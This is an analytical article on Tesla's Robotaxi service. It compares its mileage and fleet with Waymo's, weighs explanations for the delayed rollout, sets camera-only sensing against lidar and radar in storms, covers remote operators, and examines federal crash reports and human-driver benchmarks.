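In late October, Lambert compared Tesla's best week, 558,000 miles, with Waymo's weekly average of 3.90 million, about seven times as much. At the December rate of 230,400 miles a day, Tesla would drive about 1.61 million miles a week, and Waymo's average would be 2.4 times that.

The second comparison favors Tesla because it uses a Tesla figure from December but a Waymo figure from the spring. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so its 3.90 million miles a week is an average for April to June and leaves out any growth over the summer and autumn. If Waymo had grown by half since the spring, it would be driving about 5.9 million miles a week, or 3.6 times Tesla's figure.

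To keep a sevenfold lead, Waymo would need to drive more than 11 million miles a week, nearly three times its spring average. Its lead has therefore probably narrowed a lot, though Waymo is almost certainly still well ahead.

Musk's claim that Tesla had beaten Waymo in Austin had the same weakness. Lambert noted that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week ever, 438,000 miles, with Waymo's spring average of 406,000. Tesla's Austin mileage had risen 30% in one week, so it may well have pulled clearly ahead since then.

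The two companies also count slightly different things. Waymo reports rider-only miles, which have no human driver in the car. Tesla reports miles with no safety monitor aboard, but an employee may still have been close by. When Tesla first took monitors out of its Austin cars, it had them follow in another car, according to Dow, so at least the early unsupervised miles were less independent than the name suggests. Tesla also now allows occasional remote control.

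Waymo's lead in total miles driven is much larger. It had logged 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June, about 27 times Tesla's total in December.

Kothari made a comparison more favorable to Tesla, noting that Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million. Tesla has grown faster since its launch, but Waymo's ten years include the time it spent inventing and testing its system, while Tesla's count excludes the years it spent developing FSD in customers' cars.

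Tesla first passed Waymo in registered vehicles in Texas on November 10, briefly lost the lead, and regained it on November 17 by registering 200 Cybercabs in one day. That gave Tesla 1,507 vehicles to Waymo's 1,321, according to IT之家, which warned that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers.

Many of the vehicles Tesla had registered were probably not in service. Two weeks later, Robotaxi Tracker put Tesla's active fleet in all its markets at a little over 1,300, fewer than the company had registered in Texas alone.

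The cars that were running seem to have been heavily used. Dividing 230,400 miles a day by 1,300 cars gives about 177 miles per car. The same calculation for Waymo, using its spring mileage and the 3,500 vehicles it had in July, gives about 159.

### Why was Tesla late?

Robotaxi stayed at a few dozen cars for a year, and then its mileage grew sixteenfold in under four months. People have offered five reasons for the delay, and some explain both facts better than others.

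A shortage of vehicles is the least convincing explanation for the delay. The Orlando cars are Model Ys, which Tesla makes in large numbers. Juurikas wrote in July that the company was stockpiling Cybercabs and, in some markets, Model Ys with the rear camera washer that identifies them as intended for robotaxi use.

The Cybercab began carrying the public in September, after Tesla's average daily mileage had already risen about sevenfold. By mid-November, Cybercabs made up just over half of Tesla's registered fleet in Texas.

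Permits explain the locations of Tesla's expansion better than its timing. Tesla has no permit to carry passengers without a driver in California and had done little to earn one. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) contrasted the 562 test miles that Tesla had logged there since 2016 with Waymo's 13 million. Tesla also listed permitting among its remaining work for new markets, along with testing and training for emergency crews, so permits may have delayed the service in Phoenix and Las Vegas.

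Regulatory obstacles do not explain the small fleets in Texas and Florida, where Kothari found fewer of them. Waymo opened in Orlando five months before Tesla did.

The timing of Tesla's announcements is consistent with a wish to impress investors. Tesla opened cities just before two earnings reports, and it announced the 10 million miles and the larger Austin zone shortly before its annual shareholder meeting. This motive might also explain why Tesla spread a small fleet over so many cities.

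A desire for well-timed announcements does not explain the delay well. If Tesla had cared only about the announcement, it could have put two cars in Miami on June 30 and met its deadline, but it opened there on July 3. Well-timed announcements also could not have produced millions of driverless miles in the autumn.

The remaining explanations are safety testing, which Musk cites, and unready software, which his critics cite. They overlap, because a company holds cars back for testing when it is not yet sure of the software. Both fit a fleet that stayed small and then grew quickly once the software improved. They also fit the drop in Texas cars before July if Tesla withdrew cars to fix a problem, but it may have moved some to Florida instead.

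Drivers' reports suggest that Tesla's self-driving software was far from ready in 2025. Elias Martinez's FSD Community Tracker collects data from Tesla owners, including critical disengagements, when the driver takes over to prevent something dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that the latest public version had a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. Martinez thought the Austin cars were using similar software.

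At one failure every 340 miles, a robotaxi driving 177 miles a day would fail about once every two days. Tesla's December fleet would have had nearly 700 dangerous moments a day with nobody at the wheel. The owners' reports behind this rate are not a controlled test, and Tesla used different software in Austin. But if the reports were even roughly right, more cars and permits could not have brought a driverless service to half the country by the end of 2025.

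Caution is a reasonable defense of the small fleet, but not of Musk's forecast, which he made when every Robotaxi in Austin still had an employee aboard.

The growth since August may mean that Tesla's software has become reliable enough to justify many more cars, as Musk said it would, or that Tesla has become willing to accept more risk. Either change would put more cars on the road and increase mileage, so telling them apart would require data on how the cars drive and how often they crash.

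## How the cars drive, and whether cameras are enough

Tesla's Robotaxis in Orlando rely on cameras to see the road. They have no lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and no radar, which does something similar with radio waves. Waymo uses all three. Its newest system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, according to Potter in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

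Cameras are enough for most ordinary driving, since Tesla's cars have covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. The dispute is about whether they are enough when visibility is poor, such as in heavy rain, glare or darkness. This matters in Orlando because thunderstorms are common there on summer afternoons.

### From camera images to steering

Tesla's driving software is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers have written. Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, explained it to computer vision researchers. In outline, it works like this:

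1. Seven or eight cameras, depending on the vehicle, film the surroundings in 5-megapixel video.
2. The network takes in the recent video, the planned route, and measurements of the car's speed and motion.
3. It produces the next steering and acceleration commands, and the car carries them out.
4. The cycle repeats many times a second.

The network reduces its input to two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on the talk's slides, gives a calculation of the input for 30 seconds of driving. Seven cameras running at 36 frames a second produce 7,560 images, and each image divides into 200,000 squares of 5 by 5 pixels. That makes about 1.5 billion pieces of video, and Elluswamy put the total input at around two billion.

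Many self-driving systems use one program to identify cars, people and lanes, and another to plan a path around them. Tesla used to do this too, but Elluswamy said that the first program can lose information the second one needs, and that good driving is hard to write down as rules. His example was a large puddle on a two-way road. A driver can see that the oncoming lane is empty and steer around the water. An engineer writing rules would have to decide in advance how bad it is to drive through a puddle compared with driving on the wrong side of the road.

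Tesla's network learns such judgments from human drivers. Elluswamy said the company's customers provide 500 years of driving data every day. Most of it is uneventful, so Tesla uses software triggers to pick out rare situations for training. He said in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that training adjusts the entire network at once, from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

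With a single network, engineers can't easily tell why it did something. Elluswamy responded that the same network can also produce a 3D map of the space around the car, label traffic lights and road edges, and explain a decision in words. These outputs help engineers find mistakes but don't steer the car, so the network could map a pedestrian correctly and still brake too late.

Tesla also tests new software in a simulator, a neural network that generates video for all eight cameras. Engineers can replay an old failure to see whether the new version does better, or make another car suddenly cut across the road. Elluswamy called testing the hardest part of the work. Tesla trained the simulator on recorded driving, so it may be least realistic in conditions that the company's cars have rarely filmed.

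### What Tesla has disclosed

In July 2026, the fleet was running early builds of FSD version 15. On that month's earnings call, Elluswamy said that Tesla had planned about seven major improvements for this version and that the Robotaxis' builds included 40% of them, according to the Tesla transcript. He did not list the improvements in his prepared remarks, so it is unclear whether any concerned rain or darkness.

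Tesla has said less about the onboard computer. Elluswamy said in 2025 that a car that had delivered itself to a customer in Austin used ordinary production cameras and the same computer as other Teslas. Older cars have a weaker computer called Hardware 3. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that in October the company skipped a question about upgrading them, while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars the following year. The upgrade question probably doesn't affect the Orlando fleet, but it matters for Musk's old promise that owners could turn their cars into robotaxis.

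A camera also needs a clear view. The Model Y's wipers keep the glass clean in front of its forward cameras, and the cars Tesla has prepared for Robotaxi have a washer for the rear camera. There is no public information on how well the side cameras stay clear in a downpour.

Tesla's cars use ordinary navigation maps, but not detailed ones like Waymo's. Tesla does not appear to have published how many test miles it drove in Orlando before the launch, or how hard it must rain before the cars stop taking passengers.

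### What can a remote operator do?

When the software cannot work out how to continue, the car can stop and request help from a remote operator employed by Tesla. Tesla described the operators' work in a March 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the use of remote operators across the industry. They work in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California, and answer requests from a queue without watching each car continuously.

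An operator can advise the car, change its path or destination, lock and unlock the doors, restart its systems, or nudge it a short distance forward or backward. As a last resort, the operator can drive it. The car must be moving at no more than 2 mph when the operator takes over, and its speed cannot then exceed 10 mph, though another passage in the letter requires the car to be stationary at takeover. Tesla intends operators to drive only to move a stuck car out of a bad position, not to complete a trip.

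The low speed limit makes sense because the operator sees the road slightly late and each command takes time to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla gave the senator no delay figures. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator and 80 in the other direction.

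With Motional's delays, a car would travel about five and a half feet at 10 mph, or 22 feet at 40 mph, before it could respond, even if the remote operator reacted instantly. At normal speed, a remote operator therefore cannot intervene in time when a hazard appears suddenly, so the car has to avoid the collision itself.

Storms make remote help less dependable. Bad weather can slow the connection, as Markey's office warned in its original letter to the companies. The operator also depends on the car's cameras, so if water on a lens hides a pedestrian from the software, it may hide the pedestrian from the operator too.

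A car that stops safely by itself and then waits for someone to get it moving can still qualify as Level 4. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) accepts that remote driving does not disqualify the company from Level 4, but points to five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving and to the lack of any similar report from Waymo.

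Waymo's remote staff give advice that the car can reject. The company told Markey in February that it had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

"Driverless" is a fair word for the normal part of an Orlando ride, but people are still involved. Tesla and the six other companies that Markey questioned all refused to say how often their cars need help, so it is unknown how much the cars depend on people.

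### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's main argument is that people drive with their eyes, so a car should be able to drive with cameras. FOX 13 News called this the company's guiding philosophy in its coverage of the Florida launch. Human driving does show that sight can be enough to drive at a human level, but not that today's cameras and software match a person's eyes and brain. People also crash more often when they cannot see well, so a robotaxi company that promises to be much safer than human drivers may need cars that sense the road better than people do.

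Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo, a Tesla competitor, makes a related objection. Potter quotes him as saying that camera-only systems have "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", meaning that more data and training will eventually stop making them much safer. Tesla's results so far neither confirm nor refute this prediction.

Tesla's second argument, that using only cameras costs less, has become weaker. Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, when it was expensive. The electric carmaker Rivian now says a lidar unit costs a few hundred dollars. Tesla's Robotaxis average about 177 miles a day, or 65,000 miles a year, so even $2,000 of extra sensors would add only about three cents a mile in the first year. The saving matters more for Tesla's consumer cars, which it sells in large numbers and also wants to make driverless.

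Tesla's supporters also say that extra sensors can produce conflicting readings. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road, the software has to choose which reading to use. If it chooses wrong, the car either brakes unnecessarily or hits the obstacle.

Some evidence suggests that combining sensors is difficult. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, 2026) tested five systems that combine cameras with radar, using both normal and deliberately corrupted inputs. The systems relied heavily on the detailed camera images, and they filtered the sparse radar data and gave it less weight. Adding radar therefore doesn't guarantee safety when the camera is wrong.

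But Zhou's paper recommends better software rather than removing the radar. The software would estimate how reliable each sensor is at that moment, check the sensors against each other, and cope safely if one fails. The conflict argument shows that extra sensors need good software, as cameras do.

### The case for other sensors

A lidar measures distance directly by timing a pulse of light, which takes about 200 nanoseconds to reach an object 100 feet away and return. A camera records only brightness and color, so the software has to infer distance from clues such as an object's apparent size and how it moves between frames.

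Tesla says its network has learned to infer distance well from camera images, and the 3D maps that Elluswamy showed partly support that claim. In good light, a small error in distance rarely matters. Distance is harder to infer when the image is poor, because the visual clues are fainter.

Darkness is one such case. On October 3, 2026, Musk said the main problem Tesla was trying to solve at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026) replied in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that lidar and radar can handle this. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works as well at night as in daylight, though few of its pulses would hit something as small as a kitten from far away.

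Musk maintained that cameras see very well in the dark if the AI works from the "photon count". He apparently meant the raw light readings from the camera sensor, before a processor turns them into an ordinary picture. Raw readings can preserve faint details that processing would remove, but they cannot restore light that never reached the sensor. By mid-November, Tesla's Model Ys in Dallas were running all night, so the company had evidently become more confident soon after Musk's remarks. It has not published tests showing whether it solved the pet problem.

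Glare, fog and dust have caused more serious trouble for the version of FSD that Tesla sells to car owners. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. The agency is examining nine crashes, one fatal, in which the software may have failed to detect that the cameras could not see properly. In several, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, Just Auto reported. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021.

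These crashes involved cars with human drivers, and the Robotaxis run newer software. But the fault would be worse in a Robotaxi. NHTSA is concerned that FSD did not warn the driver in time, and the Orlando cars have no driver, so the car itself must detect when its cameras are impaired and then slow down. In a request to Tesla for more information, the agency described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common conditions.

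Finally, critics argue that different sensors fail in different ways. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100. If the failures were unrelated, both would miss only one pedestrian in 100,000. In practice, a storm can affect both at once, so the benefit would be smaller, but it could still be large.

Recent research on bad weather broadly supports the critics, though it finds that lidar suffers too. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes how rain, fog and low light reduce the contrast of camera images and how scattering makes lidar data sparse and unstable. Radar holds up better but shows shapes only roughly. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) similarly finds radar the most resistant to poor visibility, and notes that it measures speed directly.

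Radar, which Tesla's cars used to have, would probably help more in heavy rain than lidar, though most of the public argument is about lidar. Any system still needs cameras to read signs and traffic lights.

Water or dirt can also block part of a camera's image while leaving the rest clear. *RAF* (2026) says that earlier systems combining all three sensors did not deal with this, and proposes adjusting how much the software relies on each sensor. These papers explain why engineers expect cameras alone to have more trouble, but they concern research systems, so they do not show how often Tesla's own network fails in rain.

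### A thunderstorm at dusk

A Robotaxi on Semoran Boulevard at 8:30 on a July evening might be traveling at 35 mph in fading light, with a thunderstorm just starting, when a person in dark clothes steps into the road.

On a wet road, the car might travel 26 feet in the half second its software takes to respond, then about 82 feet under firm braking, for a total stopping distance of about 110 feet. To avoid hitting someone who stays in its path, the car has to detect the person at least that far away.

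| Sensor | Effect of the storm | What it could still detect at 110 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Rain and fading light reduce contrast; headlights reflect off the wet road | An outline or movement, possibly late |
| Lidar | Raindrops scatter some of the pulses | A sparse group of points at a measured distance |
| Radar | Little effect | Something at a measured distance, with a vague shape |

Tesla's car has only cameras to detect a person at night. They may well be enough, because streetlights could outline the person and several frames of video show more than a single frame does. But if the person is standing against a dark background, or a bright reflection covers that part of the image, the car's neural network may not detect them until they are much closer.

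Waymo's car would have the same difficulty with its cameras, but its lidar does not need daylight. A few lidar points in the shape of a person, together with a weak radar signal at the same distance, would be a good reason to brake. Neither sensor is certain to work, because raindrops can produce false lidar points, and radar may have trouble distinguishing a person crossing at a right angle, who moves neither toward the car nor away from it, from a stationary object.

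Tesla's car can make up for much of its disadvantage by slowing down, as a careful human driver does. At 25 mph it would need only about 60 feet to stop, a little over half as much. But the car has to detect that its view has become worse, and NHTSA is investigating that ability.

### How the services have behaved in rain

Little public evidence shows how the Orlando cars handle storms. The best-known example of Tesla stopping a ride for weather comes from Austin. Futurism reported that the company called two passengers mid-ride and asked them to get out because bad weather was coming. They were left in a windy field, and the app gave high demand as the reason. Moments later they ordered another Robotaxi, which took them back to where they had started.

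Ending a ride before a storm is safer than driving into one the car can't handle, but in Orlando it could leave passengers standing beside a six-lane road in lightning. The second booking suggests that Tesla was not applying its weather limit consistently, or that the limit had changed within minutes.

A video from July 5, two days after the Miami launch, gives a different impression. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Navigates Flooded Streets Autonomously in Miami* (2026) describes a Robotaxi driving steadily along a flooded street with nobody at the wheel, and presents this as an achievement. But one successful drive is little evidence of how often such drives go wrong. It is also debatable whether the car should have been there, because shallow-looking water can hide a stalled vehicle or missing pavement (UPI, 2026).

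In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, according to CBT News. The next month another Waymo car got stuck in Atlanta during a downpour. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta and its four Texas cities, but not in Orlando, according to Dallas Express' *Waymo Suspends Dallas, Austin, Houston Robotaxis After Flood Incidents* and AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*.

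These failures happened to cars with lidar and radar, so Tesla's supporters can reasonably say that adding sensors does not solve the problem of bad weather. But the main cause seems to have been the software's poor response to what the sensors detected. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, in Transport Topics, explains that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software might keep driving after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

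The problem continued after the recall. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November after several cars stalled on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Tesla has had fewer publicized failures of this kind, but it also has far fewer cars, which have driven far fewer miles.

### From one city to the next

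Elluswamy says that Tesla's approach works across different vehicles, places and weather. Much of what the network learns should transfer, because a red light means the same thing in Orlando as in Austin, and Tesla's customers have been recording their driving all over the country for years.

Orlando also has its own awkward junctions, roads that flood, and storms that can arrive with little warning, and its visitors often drive rental cars on unfamiliar roads. Miami and Tampa are therefore better comparisons than Austin, but Tesla had little or no experience carrying passengers in either city when it opened in Orlando.

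A self-driving system can do well in one place and then meet an unfamiliar problem in another. Waymo had run a driverless service for years when it opened in San Antonio in February 2026, but it had to stop there two months later because of a flood.

A large national mileage total can also include little driving in the conditions that matter most. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in heavy rain at dusk or at night. A million miles would then include only 10,000 miles of it. If the cars had a serious failure in those conditions once every 3,300 miles on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of driving all 10,000 miles without one. So a million miles without a serious failure could not rule out a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a city with frequent storms.

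The 380,000 miles that Elluswamy cited as proof in July are even weaker evidence that cameras are enough. Potter reports that Tesla had cut its hours back to 10 p.m. in all its markets before October, so many of those miles were probably driven on a schedule that left out the darkest part of the night. If Tesla also stopped the cars before storms, as it did in Austin, the total would leave out some of the worst weather too.

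To settle whether cameras are enough in Orlando, Tesla would need to publish its miles and failures there by weather and time of day, along with how often it suspended the service. It would also need to separate the results by software version, because an update can fix one weakness and introduce another.

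## What the crash record shows

Tesla's driverless cars have had frequent minor crashes and very few that hurt anyone. Motorhead counted 24 crashes of Robotaxis with no safety monitor aboard from May to September 2026. Those cars had driven nearly 2 million miles since January, which is about one crash every 83,000 miles.

Tesla's crash rate looks six times as high as that of human drivers when only police-reported human crashes are counted, but about average against an estimate that includes unreported minor crashes. The injury record is better, though the sources disagree about whether anyone has been injured.

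Press coverage of the crash reports mentions no crash in Orlando. But Tesla had so few cars there that even a fairly unsafe service could have avoided a crash.

### Where the figures come from

Companies that run automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Waymo describes the threshold as any physical contact that causes or allegedly causes property damage, injury or death. Many of these contacts are too minor for anyone to call the police. Companies report more serious crashes within five days and the rest monthly, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*.

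A crash report includes the place, the speed, any injuries and a short narrative. It does not give the fleet's total mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. The company writes the narrative itself. In one report from June 2026, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but listed its car as "Backing" in another field. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) pointed out the contradiction.

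Tesla withheld its crash narratives from the public for most of a year, marking every one as confidential business information and arguing that it would "suffer financial harm" if they became public. Waymo, Zoox and other operators published detailed accounts under the same order. In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 narratives it had filed by then, as Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* describes.

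The release made Tesla look better because other people's mistakes had caused several of the crashes, but the dispute over secrecy continued. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions still limit what the public can learn about crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. Those crashes involve customers' cars, not Robotaxis.

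Tesla first published its Robotaxi safety report on October 22, 2026. The report includes mileage, which the federal reports lack. According to DoNews, Tesla claimed in the first edition that there were no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 3.1 million miles. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over the same distance.

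Tesla's three zeros count outcomes worse than those of most crashes in the federal reports, so a Robotaxi that scrapes a pole can add to the federal count without changing any of the zeros.

### Crashes with a safety monitor aboard

By mid-February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in about eight months of service in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January, which works out to one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's cars had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November, and Fortune assumed that they continued at a similar pace.

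The 17 narratives that Tesla released in May cover July 2025 to March 2026. Every car had a safety monitor aboard. Sorting the crashes by what happened gives this breakdown:

| What happened | Crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | Rear-end collisions at red lights; a city bus scraping past |
| Tesla's software hit a fixed or parked object | 5 | A metal chain; a trailer hitch; a wooden pole |
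| A remote operator hit something | 2 | A metal fence; a construction barricade |
| Other | 2 | A dog running into the road; a punctured tire |

Tesla's software and staff caused seven of the 17 crashes, and other road users caused eight. Electrek concluded correctly that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, but Tesla is also responsible for crashes caused by its remote operators.

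Nearly all of the crashes were slow. The average speed was 5.9 mph, and the fastest was the collision with the dog, which ran off after being hit at 27 mph. Two people had minor injuries, both in July 2025. One was a safety monitor who reported pain after an SUV rear-ended the car, which was creeping forward at 2 mph while waiting to turn right. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* dates one of the injuries to October, but neither narrative supports that date.

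Electrek suggested the car's hesitation may have contributed to that collision. Drivers behind a robotaxi may expect it to go when it doesn't, and Waymo's cars are also often rear-ended. A cautious car can have avoidable crashes even when it isn't legally at fault.

The five collisions with fixed or parked objects are more worrying, because no other driver was involved. Several of the objects were thin or stuck out unusually, and two of the crashes happened while the car was reversing. Electrek suspected that radar or ultrasonic sensors, which detect nearby objects with sound, could have helped. In May 2026 a Tesla in Dallas drove into a thin metal chain across a parking lot entrance, eight months after one in Austin did the same, so Tesla had evidently not fixed the problem completely.

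The monitors were there to prevent crashes and presumably prevented some. The rate of one crash per 57,000 miles therefore describes the software and a human together, and the software alone might have done worse.

### Crashes with no monitor aboard

Tesla began removing its monitors in January 2026, and the first crashes without them appear in the federal data for May. Motorhead counted three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September.

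Other drivers caused at least four of the six crashes in May and June, going by Tesla's narratives:

- **Austin, May:** a construction truck stopped abruptly, then reversed into the Tesla.
- **Dallas, May:** the Tesla drove into the metal chain.
- **Houston, May:** a remote operator drove the Tesla into a tree stump.
- **Austin, June:** an SUV reversed into the Tesla in a parking lot. This is the report with the contradictory entry.
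- **Austin, June:** an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the Tesla, which was waiting at a red light.
- **Dallas, June:** a parked vehicle reversed into the Tesla, which was parked in an alley.

There is less public detail about the 15 crashes in August and September. *TechRadar* covered one incident from that summer in *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*.

The number of crashes rose in August and September, which Motorhead describes as a surge, but mileage rose too. Tesla's announcements imply that its driverless cars covered roughly 500,000 miles by the end of July, 450,000 in August and a million in September. That gives about one crash per 56,000 miles up to July, one per 50,000 in August and one per 167,000 in September.

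September was therefore the best month by a wide margin. Six crashes are too few to establish a trend, and late reports could raise the number. But if the rate stays near September's level, Tesla's autumn growth did not come simply from accepting more risk.

### Did anyone get hurt?

Motorhead found that one of the driverless crashes in August or September led to a hospital visit. Tesla claims in its safety report covering those months that nobody was injured. Both accounts depend on information from Tesla.

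The Cybercab, a two-seat model, may be part of the explanation. By mid-November, federal data included eight Cybercab crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a human supervisor in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah.

The driverless Cybercab crashes were slow. One car seems to have hit a pothole at 5 mph, one to have been bumped by another car in a parking lot, one to have been in a rear-end collision in traffic, and one to have driven across a sidewalk and off the curb at 3 mph. The supervised cars crashed at higher speeds, including one at 11 mph in Lehi. Another Cybercab collided with a passenger car at 53 mph, and Tesla listed the injuries as unknown.

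Loynds links the hospital visit to a 5 mph crash in Austin but does not say whether that car had a human supervisor. Webtekno's Turkish article *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver aboard, which does not fit a 5 mph crash.

If the hospital case involved a supervised test car, Motorhead has put it in the wrong category and Tesla's count of zero injuries may be correct. If the car was driverless, Tesla has either left an injury out of its report or used a narrower definition of one. Either way, very few injuries have been reported for the distance driven.

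### Crashes by remote operators

Remote operators had crashed five Robotaxis by September, three of them after Tesla began removing its monitors. In July 2025 an operator took over a car that would not move forward, drove it up a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Another operator drove a Robotaxi into a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026.

The Houston crash in May 2026 happened on a dead-end street. The car had stopped and needed help getting out, and the operator took it over a grassy slope and into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

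Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek stressed, because companies file these reports only after a crash. Judging the safety of remote interventions also requires their total number, which Tesla does not disclose. Five crashes in 50 interventions would be alarming, while five in 50,000 would be a good record.

Motorhead found no crash in which a remote operator was driving among more than 2,700 reports filed by Waymo and Zoox since 2021. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars instead of steering them, so this type of crash largely results from Tesla's choice to let people drive its cars remotely. The low speed limit makes a serious injury unlikely, although the fence crash did cause a minor one.

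Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five cases, even though a person was driving. In two of the reports, the driver field did not list a remote operator, and only the narrative shows that one was driving. Before Tesla released its narratives, readers of those two reports would likely have blamed the software.

### Has there been a crash in Orlando?

According to coverage of the federal reports, Robotaxis have crashed in Austin, Dallas and Houston. The Tampa crash involved a Cybercab with a human supervisor and damaged only property. None of the coverage mentions a crash in Orlando, but little has been published about where the August and September crashes happened.

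The Orlando cars had not driven far. According to Alvarez, Robotaxi Tracker had identified only two Tesla cars in the city in mid-August, compared with 143 in Austin. Even if each drove 177 miles a day, the national average for December, the two would cover less than 11,000 miles in a month. The tracker may have missed some cars, but there was no sign of a large fleet.

If the Orlando cars had driven 100,000 miles by mid-October, which is a guess, Tesla's national rate of one crash per 83,000 miles would imply an average of 1.2 crashes and about a 30% chance of none. At twice that rate, the chance of none would still be about 9%. A clean record in Orlando would therefore be only weak evidence of safety.

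### How often do people crash?

Fortune compared Tesla's early crash record in Austin with two figures for human drivers. Tesla puts the US average at one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would make the Austin cars four times worse. The other figure is one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which would make them almost nine times worse.

Much of the gap between these figures probably comes from the difference between counting crashes and counting the vehicles in them. Tesla says it divides the miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles involved in collisions, so a collision between two cars counts twice. The 229,000-mile figure is the better one for judging a Robotaxi because it is based on how often a particular car is in a crash.

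The figure for human drivers, one reported collision per 229,000 miles, still understates how often people crash, because it appears to rest largely on police records. Drivers who scrape a pole rarely call the police. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported, and elsewhere on the same page puts it at nearly 70%. If the police hear about only 40% of minor collisions, the actual rate is about one collision per 92,000 miles.

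The choice makes a large difference to how Tesla's 24 driverless crashes look:

| Human benchmark | Expected in 2 million miles | Tesla's 24 crashes compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 4 | 6 times as many |
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles | 8.7 | 2.7 times as many |
| One per 92,000 miles, allowing for unreported collisions | 22 | About the same |

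The last benchmark is rough. People report crashes with injuries more often than scrapes, so the adjustment is slightly too large. But the federal order also covers contacts that most drivers would soon forget, such as touching a chain at 5 mph. In 41% of Waymo's federally reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

A fair comparison between Tesla's crash figures and a human benchmark treats crashes caused by other drivers the same way in both. Human benchmarks normally include these crashes, such as when a driver is hit while waiting at a red light. Tesla's supporters sometimes want to leave them out of the company's figures, which would be fair only if the benchmark left them out too.

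Crash rates also depend on where the cars drive. A national average includes long freeway journeys, while Robotaxis mostly drive on city streets with junctions, parked cars and pedestrians. Waymo's estimates for human drivers on surface streets range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so comparing a company with drivers in the wrong city could make it appear three times safer.

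Other differences favor Tesla. Until the autumn its service closed late in the evening, and Tesla has ended rides because of approaching storms. The average for human drivers includes crashes late at night and in storms.

The number of minor crashes does not show whether Tesla's cars drive better or worse than people.

### What "zero notable incidents" can prove

The 380,000 unsupervised miles that Elluswamy cited in July would have been too few to show that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers, even if the cars had avoided every minor collision.

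At one collision per 229,000 miles, an average driver would average about 1.7 collisions over 380,000 miles (380,000 ÷ 229,000). If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none over that distance is e^(−380,000/229,000), or about 19%, so about one in five average drivers would finish without a collision.

Live in the Future used the same method but reached 35% because its benchmark was different, equivalent to about one incident per 360,000 miles. It calculated that Tesla would need nearly three times as many miles for an incident-free record to be statistically significant.

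The rule of three estimates the highest crash rate that is still plausible after a distance driven with no crashes, which is three divided by that distance. For 380,000 miles without a crash, that rate is about one per 127,000 miles, nearly twice Tesla's figure for the average driver. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of driving that far with no crashes would be less than 5%.

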